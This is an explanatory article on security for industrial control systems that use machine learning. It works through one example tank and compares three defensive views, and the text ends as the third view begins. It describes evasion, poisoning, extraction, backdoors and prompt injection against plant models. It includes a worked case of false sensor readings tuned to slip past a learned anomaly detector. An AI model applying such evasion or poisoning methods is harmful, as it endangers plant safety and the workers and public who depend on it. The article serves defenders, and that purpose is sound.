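# Industrial security and attacks on machine learning: why established protection concepts are being questioned

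## How industrial plants are protected, and where machine learning sits in them

Power stations, waterworks, refineries and factories run on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. The defences engineers have developed over decades broadly consist of separating plant networks from office networks, checking who may connect, monitoring traffic, and fitting safety equipment that still works when other systems fail. Most of these practices took shape before plants made much use of machine learning, which is software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Plants now use it to detect faults and plan maintenance, and some let it set the target values for their controllers. Researchers have shown attacks that work by feeding a model misleading inputs or corrupting the model, and since 2025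 intruders have also used AI to carry out break-ins. People in the field disagree about how much of the older practice is still adequate.

### One tank

A very small example plant has a single tank, three metres high, with a floor area of two square metres. A pump pushes liquid in through a pipe, and a flow sensor on that pipe measures how much arrives. A level sensor measures the height of the liquid in the tank. A valve at the bottom lets the liquid out to the rest of the plant. The operators want the level to stay at two metres, a target value called the setpoint.

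A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and switches, can keep the liquid in a tank at a level of 2 metres. According to Kumar and Vardhan's *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a PLC reads its inputs, runs its program on them, sets its outputs and starts again, typically within milliseconds. If the sensor reads 1.95 metres, the program speeds the pump up; at 2.05 metres, it slows the pump down. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this arrangement of sensor, controller and actuator a control loop. The loop is closed because the pump changes the level, which in turn changes what the pump does next. A false reading therefore directly affects how much liquid is pumped. If the sensor reports 1.5 metres when the level is actually 2, the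 PLC keeps filling the tank, as it is programmed to do.

Physics ties the readings to one another:

floor area × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow

With the valve shut and the pump delivering two litres a second, the level rises one millimetre a second. If the level reading stays constant under these conditions, at least one reading is wrong, so anyone who wants to falsify one has to account for the others.

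Supervisory control sits above the PLC. Operators watch the tank and change its setpoint on a screen called the human-machine interface. A database called the historian stores the readings, and engineers write and load PLC programs from an engineering workstation. Where the equipment is spread over a wide area, as with a pipeline or a grid, the supervisory layer is usually called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition); within a single site it is more often a distributed control system. NIST notes that loops can also stack, with one loop calculating the setpoint for another. The PLC handles a setpoint of two metres in the same way whether an operator typed it, another loop calculated it or a machine-learning model sent it.

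The last protection is the safety instrumented system, a separate control system that brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. In the example plant, it is a second level sensor at 2.8 metres, with its own small logic unit and its own switch that cuts power to the pump. If the level rises from its setpoint at one millimetre a second, it reaches that limit after a little over thirteen minutes. The system is kept separate so that the shutdown does not depend on the ordinary level sensor or the PLC being right. According to NIST, designers historically isolated safety systems completely from the control system, though some modern products let the two exchange information or combine them in one device. A safety system guards only the limits that someone thought to give it, so this one will stop an overflow but will do nothing if the tank sits at 2.4 metres all week and the product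 spoils.

### Why safety and availability come before secrecy

Office security conventionally puts the confidentiality of information first, then its integrity, then its availability. For OT, NIST gives the order as safety, then availability, integrity and confidentiality. In the tank example, an operator who cannot see the level or stop the pump may have a flood or a chemical spill within minutes, while a rival learning the level would hurt nobody. Measures that make sense on an office laptop, such as locking a user out after three wrong passwords, can therefore be dangerous in a control room. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

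The same priorities make plants slow to change. Many processes run continuously, so owners plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both vendor and owner have to test a software update before anyone installs it. OT components commonly last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and whole systems can last more than 20. Many of these machines lack the memory or computing power for encryption, and some lack password protection. Help Net Security's *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026) describes a survey of more than 1,600 security and operations leaders by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Of those surveyed, 42 per cent called old equipment that they cannot patch their biggest cybersecurity risk.

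OT devices often cannot be made more secure, so OT security relies heavily on protections around them. NIST gives the example of a PLC for which no anti-malware software exists. As a substitute, the owner places a firewall in front of it that inspects the contents of each message.

### Levels, zones and layers

The Purdue model, the usual picture of those surroundings, sorts a plant into levels. Level 0 holds the field devices, which in the example are the two sensors, the pump and the valve. The PLC is at level 1, the operator's screen and the supervisory servers are at level 2, and site-wide systems such as the historian are at level 3. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. NIST advises firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 has no direct route to anything at level 2 or below. Many plants add a buffer network between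 office and plant. A stricter option is the data diode, which lets data through in one direction only, so the historian's figures can leave but no data can come back through it.

The IEC 62443 family of industrial security standards does the same job more finely, using zones and conduits. The owner groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls every link, or conduit, between them. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that the only communication that takes place is what the owner has explicitly allowed. The PLC, the pump's drive and the operator's screen could form one zone in the example plant. The safety system would have its own zone, perhaps with a single conduit that carries its status out.

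Defence in depth combines several barriers of different kinds, so that the failure of one does not give an attacker control of the plant. NIST's layers cover management, physical security, networks, hardware and software. Some measures are low-tech, such as the key switch on the front of many PLCs. NIST advises leaving the key in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the controller.

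Monitoring is the part of this scheme where machine learning was easy to introduce. Plant traffic is far more repetitive than office traffic, since the same devices exchange the same kinds of message all day. A defender can therefore record normal traffic and raise an alarm when later traffic deviates from it.

### What these measures take for granted

This practice relies on three assumptions. They are reasonable, and good practitioners hold them with some reservations, but machine learning makes each one harder to defend.

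One assumption behind these protections is that harm arrives by an unauthorised path. Firewalls, passwords and data diodes restrict messages mainly by origin, sender and direction. The level sensor is authorised to report a level, so if it reports a false but plausible number, rules about who may communicate with whom will not catch it. NIST does tell defenders to assume no single origin of threats, and firewalls that inspect messages can reject malformed or forbidden commands. But most of the scheme has no way to detect that a reading of 1.5 metres is false.

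Another assumption is that equipment behaves as its code specifies. An engineer can read the tank's PLC program line by line, test it before start-up, and later compare the running copy with the approved one. If the two match, the controller will behave as it did in the tests. A match means much less for a learned model, because a file identical to the approved one can still produce an unforeseen output when it receives an input nobody tested. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote guidance on AI in OT with agencies from five other countries. The guidance lists the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions among the risks to plants, since it hampers fault-finding and audits. It also notes that the engineers of large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, usually build in some randomness,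 so the same input can produce different responses.

The remaining assumption is that attackers need rare process knowledge. To do damage, an attacker inside the example plant's network must also know which memory address holds the setpoint, at what height the safety system trips and how quickly the tank fills. In a real refinery there are thousands of such facts.

The best-known conventional attacks fit this picture, since outsiders prepared carefully and got in by routes that nobody had granted them. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, rewrote PLC code so that uranium centrifuges in Iran ran at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* (2026) reports that the security firm Dragos links the Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 to a group it calls ELECTRUM, which relied on a second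 group to prepare its access.

More attackers seem to be studying plants in this way. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* describes plants as having had a thin layer of "security by obscurity" because they are so complex, and Dragos thinks that layer is disappearing. In 2025 it saw several state-aligned groups map control loops by finding engineering workstations, copying configuration and alarm files, and working out where a command starts and what it moves. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* quotes the company's researchers calling this "the removal of the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences. That is a strong claim from a firm that sells OT security, and attacks with physical effects remain rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, another vendor, counted 57 worldwide in 2025. The Dragos observations support a narrower claim,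 that much of the rare knowledge such attacks require sits in files on the plant's own computers, where a patient intruder can collect it.

### Where the models are

Machine learning has entered industrial plants at nearly every level. CISA and ASD's ACSC list established and potential uses by level of the Purdue model. Predictive models are the main type at levels 0 to 3, while language models are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant.

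| Purdue level | Uses of machine learning |
|---|---|
| 0: sensors, pumps, valves | Supply the data on which models train |
| 1: PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a known safe state |
| 2: operator screens, supervisory servers | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
| 3: historian, site-wide systems | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
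| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and AI agents for office workflow; combined analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

In the example plant, the local anomaly detector would be a learned detector, a model trained on normal plant data that raises an alarm when new data do not fit. After some months of readings, it has learned how level, inflow and valve position change together, so it raises an alarm if the level falls while the pump runs and the valve is shut. A predictive maintenance model detects slower changes. If the pump needs a little more current each week to deliver the same flow, a bearing may be wearing out, and the model suggests a date for replacing it. For quality inspection, a camera further down the line photographs each container filled from the tank, and a model trained on pictures of good and bad containers rejects the bad ones.

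A soft sensor is a model that estimates a quantity that is hard to measure from others that are easy to measure. For example, the liquid may have to leave the tank at a certain thickness, which a laboratory can test only twice a day. Thicker liquid makes the pump work harder for the same flow, so a model trained on past laboratory results can estimate thickness every second from the pump's current and the flow reading. Language-model assistants answer questions from manuals, summarise alarm logs and draft work orders. AI agents also take actions on their own.

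The danger a model poses depends more on where its output goes than on the level at which it runs. When the learned detector is wrong, an operator gets a needless alarm or misses a useful one. A person can question the soft sensor's estimate if it appears on a screen, but a wrong estimate fed into a control loop moves the valve before anyone can intervene. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want plants to push data out to AI systems without giving those systems standing access back in, and they want little active control by AI without a person in the loop. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They also warn that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to function. Buying a replacement part can therefore add both a model and a new outside connection to a plant.

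### How many models can send commands

It is hard to establish how far plants follow that advice. The most direct evidence is a 2026 survey in which the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, asked industrial organisations about their own use of AI and the AI-related threats they had met. Michael Hoffman, a SANS instructor, wrote the report. SANS announced its presentation for 6 October 2026 under the title *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security*, with a product marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT as co-presenter. GovEvents' *OPSWAT* page lists the session among the events the company sponsors.

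*AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of surveyed organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the operational deployments, 26 per cent had a route for the AI system to send values or commands to control equipment, which this report calls a write-back path. Most of these paths ran through a cloud connection. Respondents were unsure whether another 26 per cent of the deployments could write back.

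Hoffman's explanation for the uncertainty is plausible. Such a system usually combines products from an AI supplier, a cloud host and a maker of control equipment, and none of them documents whether the combined system can send commands. In the example plant, a compromised write-back path could deliver a setpoint of 2.9 metres. The PLC would fill towards that level, and at best the safety system would stop the pump at 2.8 metres, causing an unplanned shutdown. Even values within limits can do harm if they change faster than the process can absorb.

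Neither the SANS announcement nor the Help Net Security article gives the number of respondents, so the margin of error on a figure such as 26 per cent is unknown. An answer of "unsure" may mean that nobody at the plant knows, or only that the respondent did not. If the write-back share held for the whole 37 per cent, about one organisation in ten would have an AI system able to command its equipment. But the 37 per cent includes pilots, so the true share could well be lower.

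Other surveys suggest that many companies use AI but few use it extensively. Help Net Security reports that 19 per cent of respondents to the Palo Alto Networks survey used AI in four or more operational areas. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) reports a survey specifically about AI in OT security, which Nozomi and another vendor paid for. A third of respondents used AI to detect threats, and 5.0 per cent had AI agents in production. Only 11.9 per cent had formally reviewed the decisions they leave to AI and identified which ones could directly affect the physical process, safety equipment or the plant's ability to keep running. This is consistent with the "unsure" answers in the SANS survey. All three surveys have ties to vendors who gain from worried customers, but I would give the "unsure" answers more weight than the adoption rates,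 because people don't admit ignorance about their own plant to look good.

### Attacks on models, and attacks run with AI

In this field, "AI attack" can mean either an attack on a machine-learning model or an attack run with AI. An attack on a model exploits what the model has learned, the input it receives or the information it reveals. In an attack run with AI, the intruder uses AI to plan, write tools or act, whether or not the target uses any AI.

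Attacks on models come in four main kinds:

- Evasion alters a model's input while the model is in use so that it gives a wrong output, as when someone shifts the tank's readings just enough for the learned detector to accept them.
- Poisoning alters training data or model updates so that the model learns something the attacker wants, for instance that a slow overfill is normal.
- Extraction copies a model, or learns about its training data, from the model's outputs or physical side effects.
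- Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model will read as part of its work, such as a maintenance note.

An attacker who understands the tank well could work out an evasion by hand, without using AI. Conversely, an intruder might use a language model to write the code that breaks into a forty-year-old pumping station with no machine learning. Someone could also use AI to search for readings that a detector will pass. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to add adversarial inputs and data poisoning to their threat models, and they expect AI-enabled attacks on existing systems to grow. A plant that uses no machine learning can ignore the four kinds of attack listed above, but it must still defend against intruders who use AI.

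## How an attack on a model differs from a conventional industrial attack

Suppose an intruder wants the example tank filled to 2.7 metres while the operators believe it is at 2 metres. The extra liquid is enough to spoil a batch, but the level stays just below the 2.8 metres at which the safety system cuts power to the pump. The intruder can either change the PLC's program or leave every program unchanged and get false readings past the learned detector.

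### One overfilled tank, two methods

The intruder breaks into the plant network and edits the PLC's code in two places. The PLC now holds the level at 2.7 metres but sends a steady reading of 2.0 metres to the operator's screen. With the valve shut and the pump delivering two litres a second, the level rises the extra 70 centimetres in just under twelve minutes.

This leaves a good deal of evidence. MITRE's *Detection of Modify Program* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit, lists three traces:

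- The network records show a write to an existing program block from a computer that is not an approved engineering workstation, outside any scheduled maintenance period.
- The program's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, no longer matches the last authorised version, and no change ticket explains why.
- The controller's own log shows a shift in the timing of its cycle, or in how it updates its inputs and outputs, just after the write.

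The learned detector should raise an alarm too, because 1,400 litres have gone into the tank and the reported level has not moved.

A careful intruder can remove some of these traces. Loading a whole new program may require stopping the controller, which operators would probably notice. But Y-Security's *T0843 Program Download*, a copy of another MITRE entry, describes online edits that leave the controller running. MITRE also advises defenders to suppress alerts for activity that fully matches approved maintenance. An intruder who works from the real engineering workstation during a maintenance period may therefore trigger no network alerts. The program's hash will still differ from the original, so comparing the two would reveal the change.

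To use false readings instead, the intruder fits a small device to the wire between the level sensor and the PLC. The device lowers the reading by a further tenth of a millimetre every second. If the valve is letting out 1.8 litres a second, the PLC responds to the falling reading as programmed, by pumping in 2 litres a second, which keeps the reported level at 2 metres. The true level rises by a tenth of a millimetre a second and reaches 2.7 metres after 7,000 seconds, or just under two hours.

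The plant installed its learned detector to catch this kind of manipulation. By the tank equation, a surplus of 0.2 litres a second should raise the level, but the reported level is flat. However, the detector has to infer the outflow from the valve's position, which is a rough guide, and mismatches of this size were common in its months of training data. The intruder chose the rate so that the detector would raise no alarm. Falsifying a sensor is an old technique that also works on plants without machine learning. It becomes an attack on a model when the intruder shapes the readings to fit what the model has learned to treat as normal.

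After those two hours, the hashes of the PLC program and the detector match the approved versions. The network records show the usual devices exchanging the usual messages. The detector's log contains two hours of normal scores, and the historian has recorded a level of 2 metres throughout. The remaining evidence of the attack is the device on the wire and the liquid itself. An engineer who totalled the flows would find that 1,400 litres more went in than came out, but a flow meter reading 10 per cent high would produce the same discrepancy.

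### The comparison

| Point | Conventional attack | Attack on a model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker exploits | A flaw in code or configuration, such as a PLC that accepts programs from any computer | A learned relation, such as how much mismatch between flow and level counts as normal |
| How it arrives | As a command, a changed program or malware | As valid data: readings, pictures, training records or text |
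| When it can begin | Usually once the equipment is running, sometimes earlier through a supplier's software | At any stage from data collection onwards, including months before installation |
| Whether a patch removes it | Often, if the vendor issues one and the plant can install it | No, though further training can make the attack harder |
| Whether a signature can describe it | Often | Rarely, because the attacker can compute new values each time |
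| How it looks beside sensor faults and drift | Like a fault at first, until someone checks the program | Possibly identical to an ageing sensor or an outdated model |
| What recovery requires | Restoring the approved program and closing the route in | Finding the false data, working out which models learned from it, and retraining those |

Most differences between attacks on models and conventional industrial attacks follow from what the attacker exploits. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) describes conventional threats as working mainly through weaknesses in communication protocols or software, while attacks on models target the model itself. The program that runs a model can also have ordinary bugs, which a vendor can fix in the usual way.

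### The root cause

Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of the German Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), explain why learned models have this weakness in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. "Connectionist" is their term for neural networks and similar models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs are right on a finite set of examples. This produces an approximate boundary between, say, "normal" and "alarm". The approximation is usually good near the examples, but it is untested elsewhere because there are far too many possible inputs to test.

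The BSI paper gives the size of the input space for several well-known networks. LeNet-5, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, takes images of 28 by 28 pixels at eight bits per pixel, which allows 2^6272 different images, a number with 1,889 digits. The detector on the example tank also has a very large input space. If it uses one minute of level, inflow and valve position, read once a second at 12 bits each, it has 2^2160 possible inputs. Six months of operation supplies only about 16 million such minutes, even if a new one starts every second.

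Almost none of those inputs would come from a real tank, so the detector can work well for years without receiving one. Ordinary testing therefore gives too much confidence, because test data come from the same narrow range of natural inputs as the training data. According to Berghoff and colleagues, the inputs that fool a model rarely turn up by chance, but an attacker can search for them efficiently. Even if a detector is right on 99.9 per cent of test data, an attacker may be able to start from almost any input and find a similar one that the detector gets wrong.

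Nobody tests a PLC program or a deep neural network on every possible input. But an engineer can see from one line of the PLC program that the pump speeds up at every level below 2 metres, while no human can translate the network's internal numbers into rules like that. Berghoff and colleagues conclude that defenders can essentially detect an attack only when the model behaves wrongly, and they add that wrong behaviour may be hard to notice.

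Their argument relies heavily on image recognition, where inputs are very large. They point out that decision trees and readable lists of rules mostly perform better than neural networks on tabular data, as in health care or finance. Sensor readings are closer to tables than to photographs, so some plants could perhaps use a readable model with little loss of performance. Such a model would still have untested regions, but an engineer could inspect them. Yet in the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, convolutional networks, a type of neural network first popular for images, appear 42 times and decision trees 6 times. One of those studies found that a single disturbance that works on many inputs is harder to build for industrial fault detection than for images. The weakness is general, but experiments are needed to show how far an attacker could exploit it in a real plant.

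### Patches and signatures

In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on software flaws, issued one on this weakness. It concerns neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts a model's numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. In simplified form, the flaw is that for an input x that the network f labels y, an attacker can find another input x′ such that

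‖x − x′‖ < ε, but f(x′) = y′

where ε is a small distance and y′ is a label of the attacker's choosing. On the tank, x could be a minute of readings that should raise an alarm, and x′ nearly the same minute with the label "normal". The effort needed in known cases ranged from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

A note of this kind normally lists a product and a fix. This one lists no vendor, because the flaw is in the algorithm, and CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training, in which developers add deliberately altered examples to the training data. This makes attacks considerably harder but does not guarantee protection. The note is old, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a NIST report that classifies these attacks, still describes machine learning as vulnerable to attacks that cause spectacular failures.

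The contrast with conventional attacks is less sharp in practice than in the table. Plants leave many known flaws unpatched for years, and an intruder may not need a flaw to change a PLC program. Kim and colleagues note that common industrial protocols such as Modbus and DNP3 offer little encryption or authentication, so a controller may execute commands from any sender. But that weakness has a known remedy. MITRE's *Modify Program* recommends code signing, which lets the owner verify that a program comes from an approved source and has not changed. Signing the detector's file would not prevent the false readings, because the file is genuine.

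In security, a "signature" is also a pattern by which monitoring software recognises a known attack. MITRE's traces of a changed program can be turned quite directly into a rule that raises an alert whenever an unlisted computer writes to a program block outside the maintenance period. An equivalent rule for the false readings is hard to write, because the sensor could correctly report any of the values and the next attacker can use a different sequence. Kim and colleagues count the ability to catch attacks without known signatures among the main advantages of learned detectors, but these detectors are themselves open to attacks that no signature describes.

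### Attacks that start before installation

Conventional attackers sometimes get in through a supplier, but attackers have more ways into a machine learning model. Berghoff and colleagues examine a model's life cycle from planning to operation and find vulnerabilities at each stage. Developers often start with a network that someone else has trained, buy data or train on rented computers, and an attacker could have tampered with any of these.

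Acceptance tests catch some poisoned models, because the developer will probably notice if the poisoned data lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor is much harder to find because the model behaves correctly until the attacker's trigger appears, and the test data almost certainly don't contain it. At the example plant, the engineers would approve the detector, record its hash and install it. Every later hash check would confirm that the backdoored model is the one they approved.

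### Faults, drift and recovery

Sensors fail far more often than anyone attacks them, and a level sensor that reads a little lower each day normally just needs maintenance. Models can also become less accurate without being attacked. CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), describes model drift, in which a model loses accuracy because it meets data unlike its training data, for instance after a change in the production process. The guidance also warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can cause needless downtime. An engineer who finds that the tank's level doesn't match its flows therefore has several innocent explanations to check before suspecting an attack.

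Some remedies for harmless faults can make an attack worse. The usual response to drift is to retrain the model on recent data. If those data include the two hours of false readings, the detector may learn to treat the mismatch as normal, which turns an evasion attack into a poisoning attack. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who exploit drift deliberately by slowly changing the data that a model keeps learning from.

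Several of the reviewed studies describe methods meant to distinguish attacks from faults by checking how process variables move together, how patterns develop over time, and whether the equipment responds to commands as it should. These methods probably work well against an intruder who ignores the physics, but one who falsifies readings to match the expected physical behavior is harder to catch, because the data then contain few of the clues the methods depend on.

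When an intruder has changed a controller's program, recovery is laborious but well understood. The engineers isolate the controller, reload the approved program, check its hash and close the route by which the intruder got in. After an attack with false readings, restoring the detector from backup may not help, because its file never changed and the backup has the same weakness. The engineers have to find the device on the wire, work out when the false readings began, remove that period from any data on which a model has trained or will train, and retrain any model that has already learned from it. While the model is out of service, operators would have to run the equipment without it, and CISA warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skill to do so. Extraction is worse in one respect, because the plant cannot get a stolen copy of the model back.

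Berghoff and colleagues recommend documenting the whole training process and cryptographically protecting the intermediate results, so that developers can later establish which data went into which model.

### What the Kim survey covers

The survey by Kim and colleagues is the broadest recent collection of research on attacks of this kind in industry, but its selection rules affect which conclusions it can support. The team, from Chonnam National University in South Korea, searched seven publishers on 1 December 2025 for work dated from 2017 to 2026. They accepted only peer-reviewed, open-access papers in English and followed references to find more. Four reviewers assessed each paper independently. They kept 101 studies, of which 55 use AI to detect attacks and 46 examine attacks on industrial AI.

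The survey sorts the 46 studies into three classes by the stage of a model's life at which the attacker interferes. Going by the references under each heading, 15 studies cover poisoning, 20 evasion and 11 extraction. Prompt injection has no class of its own, so the survey offers little on language models as targets.

The survey is limited by its open-access rule, which excludes every paper behind a subscription. Because the search admitted only open papers, the selection diagram doesn't show how many were left out. The counts therefore describe a sample of the published research. They don't show how often attackers use each method, especially since incident reports and other work without peer review were ineligible.

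The success rates in the survey also need careful interpretation, because each class of attack has its own measure. For evasion, it is the share of targeted inputs that the model classified correctly before the attacker altered them and wrongly afterwards. For a copied model, it is the share of test inputs on which the copy and the original agree. Neither rate measures physical effects, such as a tank overflowing. Not every result comes from industrial data either, since the public datasets in the reviewed studies include MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of handwritten digits and everyday pictures.

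### What the two kinds share

Many attacks on models start with a conventional break-in. Someone had to reach the tank to fit a device to the sensor wire, so a locked door and a camera would have helped. An intruder altering the readings over the network would first have needed a position between the PLC and the detector, and getting there leaves evidence that plants already look for. Berghoff and colleagues make a similar point about attacks on the training process, where the attacker is generally assumed to have full access to the developer's systems, and they propose ordinary IT security as the remedy. CISA tells owners that access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the damage can depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model.

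Some attacks on models give conventional defences little to detect or block. A plant may buy poisoned data or a backdoored model from a supplier it trusts. A sticker placed in view of an inspection camera can mislead the model without any network access. Someone with legitimate access to a model can copy its behaviour by querying it enough times.

An intruder can also combine the two methods. The changed program in the example should have set off the learned detector, because the inflow did not match the reported level. If the intruder also made the PLC report a lower inflow, the two would match and the detector would not raise an alarm. The only evidence left in the plant's records would be a program with the wrong hash and perhaps a write from the wrong computer.

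## Three views on what protection plants need

The owner of the example tank has money for one security project this year. She could close the routes intruders use to reach the plant network, starting with remote logins that need only a password. She could protect the learned detector by checking its training data and testing it with readings designed to fool it. Or she could fit an overflow pipe, so that the tank cannot overfill regardless of what the sensors, the PLC and the detector report.

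There are three views on how to protect plants that use machine learning. The established-controls view is that existing industrial security is enough if plants apply it properly. The model-protection view is that the model needs its own protection, from data collection to retirement. The engineering-limits view is that someone will eventually deceive the model, so the plant must limit the harm a deceived model can cause. Few specialists would object to any of these measures, but they disagree about which should come first and how much danger remains afterwards.

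### Fix the known weaknesses first

A model is a file on a server that receives data over one network and sends its output over another. An intruder who wants to falsify its inputs, poison it or copy it usually has to reach the server or one of the networks. Plant operators already know how to guard these, though many don't do it well. According to *Launched* (2026), Dragos' summary of its casework, the company found poor separation between office and plant networks in 81 per cent of its 2025 assessments. In 73 per cent of all the incidents it has handled, attackers had compromised logins for a VPN (an encrypted remote connection) or a jump host (the computer through which remote users enter the plant).

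Only 46 per cent of the assessments found adequate monitoring of the plant network. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Companies that pay for an assessment probably take more care than most, which would explain part of the gap.

Dragos also found that 82 per cent of organisations have no clear criteria for when odd behaviour in the plant should trigger a cyber investigation. A hardened detector is of little use if nobody at the plant knows how to respond to its alarms. Attackers have also had little reason to try unusual methods. SANS Institute's *8 Takeaways from the Dragos 2026 OT Cybersecurity Report* describes the intruders of 2025 as confident that they could keep exploiting long-standing weaknesses in network design. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* concludes that an intruder who used AI against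 a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, also relied on familiar weaknesses.

The usual programme for this view comes from Lee and Conway (2022), in *The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls*, where ICS stands for industrial control system. They wrote it for managers who cannot do everything at once and want to know where to start. They chose the controls by analysing real attacks on industrial companies, and they regard all five as minimums:

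1. An incident response plan made for control systems. The organisation picks two or three attacks that have happened in its industry and one worst case of its own, then rehearses them. The results determine what the other four controls have to achieve.
2. A defensible architecture. Staff know what their most important equipment is, divide the network into segments with few crossings, collect logs and traffic, and can cut unneeded connections in an emergency.
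3. Network visibility and monitoring. Tools that understand industrial protocols record which machine sent which command, without disturbing the process.
4. Secure remote access. The organisation lists every route in from outside and requires a second proof of identity wherever the equipment allows it.
5. Risk-based vulnerability management. Staff deal quickly with the few flaws that would help an attacker most, and block or monitor the rest. Lee and Conway put the urgent share at about 4 per cent a year, and Dragos put it at 3 per cent for 2025.

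The second and third controls address a common criticism of this view, that it only adds more prevention. Lee and Conway themselves complain that 60 to 95 per cent of the guidance in the best-known security frameworks concerns prevention, and that many organisations spend as little as 5 per cent of their resources on detection, response and recovery. They also point out that most attacks on OT need no software flaw, because an intruder who understands the process can do damage with commands that the equipment must accept in order to work. Defenders therefore had to deal with harmful but valid messages long before plants had models. One of their examples is the 2017 attack on the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant. They think monitoring would probably not have matched the attack to a known signature, but could have shown configuration changes that no work order explained.

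Their case for recording commands includes a gas turbine that started by itself while down for maintenance. The responders found in the recorded network traffic that the start command had come from an operator's new touch screen, which had been left at high brightness. That led them to a cause nobody had planned for, a moth that had landed on the screen.

On the example tank, the same records would show an edited PLC program but not the device on the sensor wire. None of the five controls covers what a model has learned. Controls based on past attacks also come later than new kinds of attack, and attacks that nobody recognised are never recorded. With so little monitoring, the absence of reported attacks on industrial models is weak evidence that they do not happen.

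The evidence comes largely from people with something to sell. Lee is the chief executive of Dragos, and Dragos' *SANS ICS 5 Critical Controls* recommends the company's own platform as an ideal starting point. The finding about stolen logins is still believable because it fits the 2021 attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline. Colonial's chief executive testified that the intruders got in through an old VPN that the company no longer used but had never switched off.

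### Protect the model from data to retirement

Even with all five controls in place at the example plant, the false readings would still get through. Kim and colleagues argue from such cases that securing plants that use AI requires a "paradigm shift" away from defences built around perimeters and protocols and towards protecting the model's whole life cycle.

Kim and colleagues argue that poisoning, evasion and extraction target different stages of a model's life, so a plant that guards only one stage leaves the others open. Success at one stage can also help an attacker at the next. For instance, an attacker who has copied the tank's detector can try thousands of false readings on the copy and send only a sequence that has already worked. Kim and colleagues therefore want sound training procedures, models built to resist manipulation, secure deployment and continuous monitoring of how the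 model behaves. They would also make resistance to attack a condition of installing a model, whereas many buyers now check only its accuracy.

Their survey groups the defences that researchers have proposed into seven types. On the tank they would work roughly as follows:

- Data governance and input restriction: the plant records where each reading came from and rejects values that break physical or statistical rules.
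- Adversarial training: the developers add simulated attacks to the training data.
- Internal representation analysis: they look inside the trained model for patterns that poisoned data tend to leave.
- Model cleansing: they try to remove a backdoor from a model that already contains one.
- Auxiliary models: a second model watches the same tank, and a disagreement between the two counts as a warning.
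- Output analysis: staff check whether the detector's scores still look like those of a clean model.
- Query throttling: the system limits how often anyone may question the model, which makes copying it slower.

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) supports the same view from the attacker's side. It catalogues attacks on AI, as MITRE's older ATT&CK does for conventional systems. The reasoning behind it is that a model depends on data and a learning process, and both give attackers openings that a conventional catalogue leaves out. ATLAS borrows its layout from ATT&CK, with the attacker's aims as column headings and the techniques for each aim underneath. Many headings, such as gaining initial access, are the same in both. The two specific to AI are getting access to a model and preparing the attack, which includes building a copy of the model, crafting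 inputs and checking that they work.

The second heading matters to the argument because an intruder who has a copy of the tank's detector can do all the preparation on their own computers, where the plant's monitoring cannot detect it. The first thing to reach the plant may be a finished sequence of readings.

Some of the practical advice is ordinary. Yockey (2023), in a symposium presentation on machine learning in autonomous control systems, recommended keeping saved model files offline, encrypting them, comparing them between training sessions and checking the model's supply chain. The list also includes multi-factor logins and regular backups, which supporters of the established controls would also recommend. Thermos (2026), in *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, argues that a single check at installation is not enough because an AI system's data, supplied components and operating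 context can all change after deployment. Thermos works for a security-testing company, which would benefit from repeated tests.

This view explains the problem better than the remedy. Kim and colleagues write that countermeasures need significantly more research, and none of the defences they list is guaranteed to work. Defending models also requires people who can retrain and test them, whom a small waterworks is unlikely to employ. And the most critical control functions may not contain a machine-learning model at all. The researchers in one surveyed study observed that real power grids rely mainly on physics-based algorithms, so they had to train a neural network to imitate one before they had a model to attack.

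### Bound what a deceived model can cause

The third view starts from the premise that nobody can show a model is impossible to deceive, because nobody can test it on every input. An engineer who accepts this asks what happens to the tank when the detector is wrong, instead of how to make the detector trustworthy.

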